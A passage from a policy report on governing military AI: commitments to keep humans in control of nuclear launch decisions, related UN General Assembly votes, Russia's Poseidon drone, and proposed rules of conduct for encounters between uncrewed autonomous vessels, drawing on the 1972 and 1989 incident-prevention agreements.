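Much of this information is already public. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have written that China and Russia worry about American technology for tracking mobile launchers, and the Livermore paper describes American worries about submarines. Officials could begin with these published fears and ask what the other side could do to ease them, without either government having to confirm how vulnerable its forces are.

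## Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, though they have told one another little about which AI systems they fear. This promise is the only substantive commitment on military AI that the United States and China have both put in writing. Governments have made several versions of it since 2022, which differ in how much of a nuclear decision they cover.

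### From the working paper of 2022 to the summits of 2026

The most widely used wording comes from a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2022. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Su and colleagues point to another passage in the working paper, which doesn't mention AI, about procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. A government that took this passage seriously might have to refuse software that speeds up decisions, even if a person still made them.

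In February 2023 the United States included a sentence on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions in a preliminary version of its Political Declaration on military AI. It had removed the sentence by the time it opened the declaration to other states that November. The wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the second Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse it.

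Two months later China accepted a shorter version. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments reported, in separate accounts of the meeting, that the presidents had agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, and Biden left office in January 2025.

The two US–China summits of autumn 2026 did not clearly go further. On AI, the September meeting mainly produced the planned dialogue and incident channel. After the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new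 front* (2026), quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The Lima wording is still the clearest statement the two governments have published about AI and nuclear weapons. The Chinese sentence is about AI in general, while Bessent's comment about military decisions was made only in spoken remarks. His wording is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

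It is unclear how many of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues counted seven in 2026. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea, which would leave five. The difference probably depends partly on whether a general remark about human responsibility counts as a policy on AI.

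### Six steps in a nuclear decision

Many people contribute to a nuclear decision, and most of them do their work before a leader hears about it. In the United States, military commands nominate, check and select targets in advance, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. In India, an executive council provides information to a political council, which alone can authorize nuclear use. The table divides a nuclear decision into six steps.

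| Step | What AI could do | What human control would require |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detect a launch in satellite and radar data | Officers who can see the underlying data and check it against a source that uses different software |
| Assessment | Estimate who attacked, with what and why | Analysts who form a view before they see the machine's, and who are free to report that they do not know |
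| Options | Match weapons to targets and rank the plans | Planners who set the criteria, and a list that always includes waiting |
| Authorization | Recommend a choice, or make it | A leader who gives a positive order and has time to refuse |
| Transmission | Route the order and confirm that it is genuine | People at both ends who can check the order, and no software that can create one |
| Delivery | Steer the weapon, evade defences, change targets | A target that people chose, and limits on what the weapon can change after launch |

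The Lima wording covers only authorization, since it refers to "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could automate warning, assessment and the drawing up of options and still keep that promise. The 2022 wording also covers steps before and after authorization. "Informing" a decision includes those first three steps, and "executing" it includes transmission and at least part of delivery.

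However, the 2022 promise applies only to "critical" actions, and Su and colleagues note that states have not spelled out which actions these are. For example, a warning program might examine 1,000 signals a day and show an officer the ten most suspicious. Two governments could both sign the promise yet disagree about whether the officer or the program is in control, because the officer judges all ten signals but the program discards the other 990 before anyone sees them.

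The early steps matter because governments tie nuclear use to facts that someone has to establish. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 lists the receipt of data on a ballistic missile launch among its conditions for nuclear use. Software that produces such data would help determine whether that condition had been met. The doctrine also calls for a judgement on whether a conventional attack poses a critical threat. That question is political, and a program that answered it with a score would obscure the political choices involved.

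A program can also influence a leader's choice by leaving out an option. Leaders in a hurry pick from a short list, and a program that ranks plans by how many enemy missiles they destroy will put waiting at the bottom or omit it. The leader would still make the decision, but would mostly be choosing among attacks. A rule that every list must include waiting, with the case for it written by a person, would add almost no burden.

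The transmission of launch orders gets less attention than the launch decision, although a false order could be as dangerous as a false warning. AI might help an intruder forge an order or help the receiving crew detect the forgery. Human control here means that software may carry and check an order but cannot produce a valid one without codes that people hold.

### In the loop and on the loop

Specialists describe a person as "in the loop" if a machine must wait for that person's approval before it acts. A person "on the loop" supervises a machine that will act unless someone stops it. Su and colleagues warn that governments may take "human control" to mean either arrangement, or something else.

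The difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is greatest when that person does not respond. Suppose a system detects an attack and gives a president five minutes to answer. If the president is only on the loop, the missiles launch unless he or she stops them, so a jammed telephone line or the president's death would start a war. Requiring the president's approval would prevent this. A pledge of human control over nuclear weapons would be close to worthless if it allowed a launch without that approval.

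Governments have a reason to want something like the second arrangement, because an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the leadership first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to deal with this fear. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command went dead, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Those officers were in the loop in the strict sense, but a machine would have judged that the country was under attack and that its leaders were gone, and the officers would have had little means of checking either judgment.

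States have argued for years about what human control means for conventional autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN summary of their views lists things an operator should be able to do, such as exercise judgement, restrict the targets and duration of an attack, and interrupt or deactivate the system. The operator also needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law. Most of this applies well to warning and planning software but badly to ballistic missiles, which nobody can interrupt after launch.

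The nuclear powers disagree about the principle of human control. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Britain holds that the right degree depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The United States prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because no operator can supervise every weapon continuously from launch to impact. It set a stricter standard for nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

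### Objections to the pledge

A common complaint is that the pledge forbids something its signatories were not planning to do. No leader is known to want a machine to take over the launch decision, and most would hate to give up that power.

That is largely true today, but it may not stay true. Su and colleagues expect that nuclear-armed states may be tempted to integrate AI more deeply to respond at machine speed, and that their positions may change with their priorities. States can more easily promise not to do something before their armed forces have bought the equipment and planned around it. The promise must also have had some drawback for states, since the United States publicly urged China and Russia to make it in May 2024 and Russia still had not clearly done so by late 2025.

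Outsiders cannot verify a state's pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. A launch system that requires human approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and states guard the code closely. That would be fatal to a treaty that required states to give up an advantage, but each state has its own reasons to keep this pledge, because a machine that launched by mistake would bring retaliation on its owner. The 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war relied on the same logic and let each side choose its own methods. The logic is weakest for a state that fears a decapitating strike, because it may see automatic retaliation as an advantage.

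A more serious worry is that the pledge could hide how much leaders rely on machines. A president who has ten minutes, a single assessment and a ranked list of plans may approve the first plan, and experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect this. The government could then say truthfully that a human had decided. The 2022 wording addresses this problem on paper, because it covers the actions that inform a decision. To put it into practice, a government could require every briefing to show which judgements came from software, and require one adviser to argue for waiting. Few governments have said anything so specific in public.

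Some states without nuclear weapons object to these commitments on principle. A promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons seems to imply that using them can be acceptable, so governments that regard any use as unlawful have good reason not to endorse it.

This concern is probably why the United States dropped the sentence from the Political Declaration in 2023. It wanted many countries to endorse the declaration, and most of those it approached had no nuclear weapons. By endorsing the February version, they would have affirmed a rule for other states' "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", a phrase that implies nuclear use is a government's ordinary right. Su and colleagues report a less specific official explanation, that American consultations with allies suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". Dropping the sentence was reasonable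 if it led more countries to endorse the rest, but it left the main American initiative on military AI without any provision on nuclear weapons.

Later events suggest that careful drafting can meet the objection. The REAIM Blueprint used the same phrase about sovereign decisions, and more than 50 states without nuclear weapons accepted it. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. They could do so without contradicting themselves because they made the demand at a conference on banning the weapons altogether, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted.

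### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution that tried to reconcile the two positions. Klare (2025) describes it in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command systems. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and its preamble adds that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. A state can therefore vote for the resolution without accepting that nuclear weapons are legitimate.

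The resolution covers more than the Lima wording. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems (NC3). It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they apply these policies. The resolution is not legally binding.

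The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

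France and the United Kingdom voted against a text that quoted their own promise of human control. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that these two countries and the United States objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. According to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones, also abstained, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks.

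The complaint is accurate about the text. The preamble welcomes AI as a possible aid to verifying disarmament but doesn't mention that AI might make warnings more reliable. Mexico could probably have conceded this point. One of its own diplomats, Braulio Fausto, acknowledged in November 2026 that AI might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Adding a sentence to that effect would show whether Western states objected to the text or to letting the Assembly set expectations for nuclear forces at all. Mennesson and Harjani suspect the second.

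Russia argued that the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the text was too narrow because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. It also thought that the drafters had ignored how differently states manage these systems and disclose information about them. Pakistan's first point is strong, given that an Indian cruise missile had struck near its command centres that May.

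A second resolution from the same session, on military AI in general, suggests that American opposition goes deeper than French and British opposition. It passed by 167 votes to 5. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose it, but the United States did, after supporting a similar text in 2024. According to Klare, the US delegation warned against a global regime that would place a critical technology under "centralized control". Better drafting might win over France and the United Kingdom, but it would be unlikely to persuade the United States while it holds that view.

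The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. Other forums had made no more progress by then. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that spring "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons", according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

### A declaration by five or nine states

A joint declaration by the P5 would be the smallest step beyond existing commitments. Four of the five have already promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Russia has said that nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first, a condition that a P5 meeting would satisfy. Experts from the five countries held an online discussion of AI and nuclear weapons in June 2024. Su and colleagues also report, citing Western studies, that Russian experts broadly agree that humans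 should stay at the centre of nuclear decisions, which seems to match near-term Russian military thinking.

Negotiators would probably use the short wording from Lima, since China has accepted it and Russia refuses to discuss degrees of human involvement. They would have to choose between a sentence that all five governments can sign and one that covers warning and planning. The governments could sign the short version and attach national statements on how each handles warning and planning. These statements would differ in length and candour, but other governments could at least compare them.

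A declaration on human control is unlikely to achieve much by itself. In January 2022 the P5 jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its president was soon making nuclear threats. The statement did not stop the threats, but it let other governments quote Russia's own words back at it. A declaration on human control would probably be useful in the same way.

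Extending the promise to all nine nuclear-armed states raises different problems. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly describe who controls them. It might still support a general statement, for example that no state should let a machine start a nuclear attack. North Korea would be harder to include because its 2022 nuclear law provides that a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may refer to orders that officers receive in advance rather than to a machine, but North Korea has strong reasons to leave its enemies unsure.

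India could join most easily, because its published procedures already reserve authorization for a political council. Retired Indian military analysts have urged more human oversight and transparency. A joint statement by India and Pakistan might reduce more risk than one by all nine nuclear-armed states, because a missile fired by either country could reach the other within minutes. The two already exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January, and in 2007 they agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. They could add a sentence on human control to that agreement without creating a new forum.

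### National laws

A government can also bind itself by law. In April 2023 American legislators from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, and in December 2024 instead adopted a milder statement of policy in its annual defence law. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

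The rejected bill was stronger in two ways. It mentioned target selection, so it also covered the earlier options step, and it banned spending, which auditors can check more easily because contracts are easier to trace than code. Unlike a president's summit promise, a law also binds later presidents, although a later legislature can repeal it. Such laws mean less where courts and parliaments can't restrain the leadership, so a Chinese law would do little to reassure American officials, while an American law might slightly reassure Chinese ones.

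### Uncrewed nuclear weapons and Poseidon

The most concrete proposal is a ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms, which CNAS included in its 2021 list of possible measures. A bomber's crew can question a strange order or turn back, but an uncrewed vessel on patrol with a nuclear weapon could lose contact, drift into foreign waters or be seized. A ban would also be easier to verify than a promise about software, since observation from satellites and ships can often show whether a large vehicle has room for people.

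Deciding which uncrewed nuclear systems to ban is difficult. Every ballistic missile is uncrewed, and for decades cruise missiles have steered themselves by matching the ground against stored maps. No nuclear power would give up these missiles. A workable ban might therefore cover only uncrewed vehicles that patrol with nuclear weapons before anyone has ordered an attack. Such a ban would affect the United States as well as Russia, because the US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber so that it could fly without a crew.

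Russia's Poseidon does not fit this definition neatly. A crewed submarine would carry this nuclear-powered underwater drone to sea. President Putin presented it in 2018 as a way to retaliate despite American missile defences, and in October 2025 he announced a test in which its reactor had run. A Russian president's order to launch it would be a human decision, so Russia could sign the Lima wording and keep Poseidon.

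After launching Poseidon, commanders might be unable to call it back, because ordinary radio signals do not travel far through seawater. It would have to navigate and avoid defences by itself throughout the journey. Its real speed is uncertain, but at 100 kilometres an hour it would take 70 hours, or nearly three days, to travel 7,000 kilometres. Commanders cannot call back a ballistic missile, but it arrives in about half an hour. While Poseidon was still on its way, the two sides could agree a ceasefire or learn that the war had begun with a false alarm.

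A ban that included Poseidon would have to be based on this feature. States could prohibit nuclear weapons that travel for more than a few hours after launch unless people can reliably cancel the attack. That rule would not affect ordinary missiles. Russia would almost certainly reject it as a demand aimed at one Russian weapon, and would want limits in return on American missile defences, which were its stated reason for building Poseidon.

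A narrower agreement might be possible sooner. Russia could promise to keep each Poseidon aboard a crewed submarine until the Russian president orders an attack, and the other nuclear powers could promise never to send nuclear weapons on uncrewed patrols. Russia would not have to give up any weapon it has announced. The others would gain some assurance that an unidentified drone in their coastal waters was not carrying a nuclear warhead, although they would have to rely on Russia's promise.

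## Rules of conduct for encounters with autonomous systems

Drones and uncrewed boats already meet rival forces at sea and in the air, and a pledge about nuclear decisions does not make those encounters safer. States have usually reduced the risks of military encounters by regulating behaviour rather than capabilities, an approach specialists call behavioural arms control. Its best-known example is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972. According to a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement does not directly affect the size, weapons or structure of either side's forces.

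Rules of conduct suit autonomous systems because a rival can watch what a drone does without inspecting its code. But diplomats wrote the existing rules for crewed ships and aircraft.

### How the agreements of 1972 and 1989 work

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships deliberately bumped each other, and each side's aircraft made threatening passes over the other's ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over the American aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The American navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

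The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement applies on and over waters outside any country's territorial sea. Ships must stay "well clear" of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations or its aircraft carriers while they launch planes. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights on the other ship's bridge. Aircraft may not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. In 1973 the two governments extended the ban on mock attacks to protect civilian vessels. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test.

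Captains announce their intentions with flags, flashing lights or radio, using the International Code of Signals and a special table that the two navies adopted in 1974. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) instructs American commanders to use plain call signs such as "Russian Warship" and explains that the agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

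The agreement sets no minimum distance in metres, but it created a committee to study whether fixed distances would work (Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). The Soviet side wanted them, while the Americans preferred a general duty of care that left their surveillance ships more freedom. The U.S. Naval Institute described the question as still unresolved 45 years later.

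Delegations from the two navies meet every year to review incidents. Between meetings, the navies communicate through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's embassies, and the American instruction stresses that these exchanges are not diplomatic protests. Commanders must send a detailed report within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart and preferably narrated video. This process lets naval officers use photographs and charts to settle a complaint before politicians take it up.

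The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities extended the idea to land and territorial waters. It covers unintended entry into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, dangerous interference with command networks, and hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area". Either government can propose, decline or withdraw from such an area. If a unit detects interference with its command network, it may tell the other side, which must stop the interference if it finds that its own forces are the cause. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year.

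The agreement applies only in peacetime and leaves the right of self-defence intact. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* reported that Soviet and American officials told the press it concerned only unintentional acts. It was not meant to prevent incidents like the Soviet downing of the South Korean airliner in 1983.

### Later codes and the first rules for uncrewed craft

Other countries copied the 1972 agreement. Raynova refers to ten similar agreements in the Euro-Atlantic area, with only small differences in wording. In Asia, states preferred voluntary codes with many members. Twenty-one navies, including those of China, Japan and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in Qingdao in April 2014. The code gives ships and naval aircraft common radio phrases, and under it commanders should not aim weapons or fire-control radars at others. It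 does not apply to coast guards. In October 2018 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted similar voluntary guidelines for encounters between military aircraft. China, the United States and six other partners supported the guidelines in principle.

The older texts do not clearly cover uncrewed craft. The 1972 agreement defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft, and a warship as one with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. In March 2023 two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and one of them struck its propeller, according to the US military. Russia denied any contact. Crowding a crewed aircraft in this way would have clearly violated the 1972 agreement, but the agreement's definition of an aircraft excludes drones.

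Some governments had begun to close this gap two years earlier. Norway and Russia signed an update to their 1990 agreement on 14 December 2021, adding remotely operated vehicles and banning harmful lasers, as High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea* reports. Both countries were increasing their military activity in the far north at the time, according to Defense News' *Norway and Russia sharpen transparency pact on warship, aircraft moves* (2021).

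Britain and Russia signed a more detailed update in May 2021. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021) deletes the word "manned" from one of the opening definitions, apparently the one for aircraft. It also requires ships to make radio contact when they come within 20 cables (3.7 kilometres) of each other by day or 30 cables (5.6 kilometres) at night, and it bans deliberate jamming of communications. Negotiators in 1972 could not agree on numerical distances of this kind, although these determine when ships must make contact, not how close they may come.

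Neither the British protocol nor the Dutch one had clearly taken effect. The British government published its protocol in June 2021 with a note that it was not in force, and the treaty record in the Dutch government's *Protocol Amending the Agreement of 19 June 1990* (2021) gives no date of entry into force. Russia invaded Ukraine two months after signing the Dutch protocol.

These updates also deal with remote control more than autonomy. A remotely operated boat still has someone who can answer the radio, even if that person is ashore. Once the boat loses its link and steers itself, their wording no longer clearly describes it.

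### How well the agreements worked

According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 agreement. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Both accounts come from American officers and officials, and the agreement was part of a general improvement in relations in the early 1970s, so it can't explain the whole decline.

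The agreement's record in years of high tension is better evidence. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo credits the agreement with helping them avoid serious incidents. After the airliner disaster of 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes Sylvester Foley, the American admiral in the Pacific, as saying that the Soviets stopped after the United States complained through the agreement's procedure.

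The agreement was much less effective when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had a right to be where it was. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The 1972 agreement did not apply in those waters. The two governments ended the dispute by negotiating a shared interpretation of the law on passage.

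The United States and China both want to avoid collisions, but China objects to American surveillance near its coast, however well the ships behave, and harassment is a way to make that surveillance more difficult. The two countries signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

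Pedrozo opposed a US–China version of the 1972 agreement. One of his reasons, that it would flatter a navy without global reach, is weaker now that China has three aircraft carriers. His point about civilian vessels is still strong. When five Chinese vessels obstructed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009, only one belonged to the navy, and the two that tried to snag the American ship's sonar cable were cargo ships. Cheap uncrewed boats without naval markings could do the same with less risk to the sender.

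### Two uncrewed boats meet

Suppose two rival navies each send a small uncrewed patrol boat with a machine gun into the same strait. Jamming cuts both boats off from their operators, and each continues its mission, as its navy intended. They approach head-on at 20 knots each, so the gap shrinks by about 20 metres a second.

The international collision regulations already apply. They require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", which cameras, microphones and radar can perhaps provide. They also require vessels meeting head-on to turn right, a rule that software can follow well and without getting tired.

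The British–Russian protocol would require contact when the boats are 3.7 kilometres apart, three minutes before they meet. Boat A broadcasts a recorded call in English. Boat B has nobody aboard to reply, and the jamming may have drowned out the call. A captain in A's place could try a signal lamp, or look through binoculars and notice the empty deck, but A's software registers only that an armed vessel has failed to answer.

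Both boats turn right and would pass safely. But A has instructions to inspect unidentified vessels from 500 metres, so it turns back towards B. B's software treats any armed vessel that comes within 1,000 metres without answering as a possible threat, so B swings its gun round to follow A. This may only be to get a better view, because small boats often carry the camera and the gun on the same mount. The 1972 agreement forbids aiming a gun at a ship because the other crew cannot tell whether a shot will follow.

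At full closing speed, A covers the distance from 1,000 metres to 500 in 24 seconds. If A's software classifies an aimed gun as an attack, A fires and B fires back, even though neither boat has malfunctioned and nobody has ordered an attack.

When the links return half an hour later, one boat has sunk. Each navy has records showing that the other boat ignored a call, closed in or aimed first, and most of these records are accurate. Each government must now judge whether the other intended the clash. If the jamming continues, the surviving boat may keep treating other vessels as hostile while its navy cannot call it off.

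Human crews have also misread each other, so a human captain would not guarantee a better outcome, but a captain can follow a vague order. CNAS gives the example of "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which an officer can interpret more readily than a program that follows fixed rules can. Newer AI models handle such language far better than the systems of 2021, but a navy would still have to trust one to use weapons unsupervised. The table shows what each existing rule requires of a captain and what a replacement would have to specify.

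| Existing rule | What a captain contributes | What a rule for uncrewed vessels would specify |
|---|---|---|
| Keep well clear | A judgement of what is safe in this weather and traffic | A minimum distance, and which vessel must move away |
| Signal intentions and answer calls | Understanding and replying | An automatic reply, and a signal that the link is down |
| No simulated attacks | A sense of how a movement looks from the other ship | A resting position for guns, with cameras on a separate mount |
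| Act with caution | Awareness that tension has risen | What the vessel does when it loses contact |
| Self-defence | A decision on whether a shot was an attack | Which acts permit return fire without human approval |
| Exchange information afterwards | An account of what happened and why | Which data each navy keeps, and who answers for the vessel |

The 1989 agreement depends even more heavily on people. Its text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), defines a commander as "the individual with authority to command or lead" a ship, aircraft, vehicle or unit. When forces stray across a border, it excuses unintentional actions "by such personnel" and entitles them to proper care and a call to their attaché. A drone that crosses because of a software fault carries no personnel, so the host state could reasonably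 argue that the procedure doesn't apply and keep the drone.

### What a new agreement could contain

In 2021, CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for such encounters. It draws on the 1972 agreement and on prize law, the rules that governed captures at sea when warships and privateers could not receive orders for months. Prize law specified which ships captains could attack, what markings they had to show and how they had to treat a captured crew. The owners of an autonomous vessel similarly have to decide how it will behave before it leaves.

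Under one part of the proposal, a vessel could use paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show other forces how autonomous it is. But many systems switch between modes, and even their own operators have sometimes misunderstood what a system was doing. CNAS warns that a signal others trust but misread could be as dangerous as no signal. It would probably work better for a boat to broadcast only that it has no one aboard and whether an operator can currently hear a call. In the example, this would have given A an innocent explanation for B's silence.

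A specified minimum distance makes more sense for machines than it did for the crews of 1972, because software measures range accurately and states cannot rely on it to be prudent. The distance would have to vary with speed. At the closing speed in the example, 1,000 metres gives about 50 seconds to react, while two boats drifting toward each other at 2 knots each would have more than eight minutes. The rule would also have to specify which boat gives way, or each state could accuse the other's boat of having come too close.

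Limits on self-defence matter most, because they determine whether a misunderstanding leads to shooting. CNAS describes a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only after someone fires on it. If both boats had followed this rule, they would have aimed at each other but not fired. Negotiators would still have to define what counts as an attack. A bullet clearly counts, but ramming, a blinding laser or a net around the propeller are harder cases, and a warning shot may look like an attack that missed.

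A navy can have an uncrewed boat hold fire until it is fired upon, because no sailors die if it waits too long. Governments also seem more willing to accept the loss of an uncrewed system. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off air strikes that he was told might kill 150 people, saying they were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. For the same reason, rivals are tempted to interfere with drones. In 2016 the Chinese navy lifted an American underwater glider out of the sea off the Philippines while its mother ship was nearby, and returned it five days later.

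States could also keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as demilitarized zones and busy airline routes. CNAS thinks this is most realistic where governments already agree that a region is in dispute and have some arrangement to keep their forces apart. The Special Caution Areas of 1989 offer a template. A government can accept this kind of restriction without conceding a territorial claim because it can withdraw at any time. Some underwater zones could also keep tracking drones away from missile submarines, but the 1972 rules don't apply below the surface, so they would be a poor starting point for those zones.

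States also have to agree on who is responsible for what a machine does. A government that could blame the software could order an attack and call it a malfunction, while a real malfunction could start a war if rivals assumed that every act of a machine was ordered. An agreement should therefore require a state to explain and pay for any damage its machine causes, without treating payment as an admission of intent.

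Space law already works roughly this way. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches an object is liable for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and Moscow eventually paid Canada three million Canadian dollars without anyone having to establish intent.

### Secrecy, exploitation and broken codes

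Armed forces will not want to reveal how their systems react. A rival that knew B's 1,000-metre threshold could plan around it. But most of these rules would require a state to disclose only what the boat does, and others would see much of that within a few encounters. A navy could announce that its uncrewed boats will not fire first without revealing its sensors, thresholds or software. It may even want to declare publicly that they will return fire, as CNAS suggests for autonomous ships, because the threat deters rivals only if they have heard it.

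Rivals could also exploit the rules they know, which is a harder problem. If uncrewed boats must keep 1,000 metres from other vessels, 20 fishing boats in a line, each blocking 1,000 metres on either side, could close a passage 40 kilometres wide. If uncrewed boats must go home when they lose their link, anyone with a jammer can clear them from a strait. Negotiators can reduce the danger from jamming by requiring a boat without a link to hold its fire but letting it stay on course. That rule would have prevented the shooting in the example, and rivals would gain little from jamming. Blocking by fishing boats is harder to prevent, because any rule that makes machines give way to people will let people force machines off course. Naval crews have the same problem with civilian vessels today, and they solve it case by case.

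CNAS's test for a good rule is whether breaking it harms the state that breaks it. Armies mostly accept surrender, for example, because enemies who expect no mercy fight to the end. Turning right passes this test, since both boats want to avoid a collision. Marking passes it only in peacetime, because a boat that broadcasts its position in war helps the enemy target it. Prize law similarly required submarines to surface and give warning before an attack, which exposed them to gunfire. Crews stopped complying in the First World War, and the rule collapsed. Negotiators would do better to limit the new rules to peacetime, as the 1989 agreement did, than to write wartime rules that no navy would keep.

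Even in peacetime, states break voluntary codes in the waters where they matter most, and the record between the United States and China justifies a good deal of pessimism. A binding text would not obviously have done better, because the two countries disagree about who may be in those waters. Still, a code can limit the harm from a clash it fails to prevent. Agreements between China and India to keep the peace along their disputed border did not stop deadly fighting there in 2020, but soldiers on both sides mostly refrained from using firearms, in line with agreements of 1996 and 2005. CNAS thinks such norms probably kept the number of deaths down. A rule that uncrewed boats never shoot first could have a similar effect, even if the boats went on harassing each other.

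Governments can begin without a new treaty. Russia and the United States could change the definitions in the 1972 agreement at one of its annual reviews, as Britain and Russia tried to do. The U.S. and Russian navies met in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), but high-level military contacts lapsed that autumn. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in February 2026 to restore them.

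Washington and Beijing could add an annex on uncrewed craft to their 2014 rules of behaviour, as they did for air encounters in 2015. There has been some Chinese interest. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, cited the Incidents at Sea agreement when he argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI. The two governments could make an annex more useful by including coast guards from the start.

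## Incident notification and crisis communication

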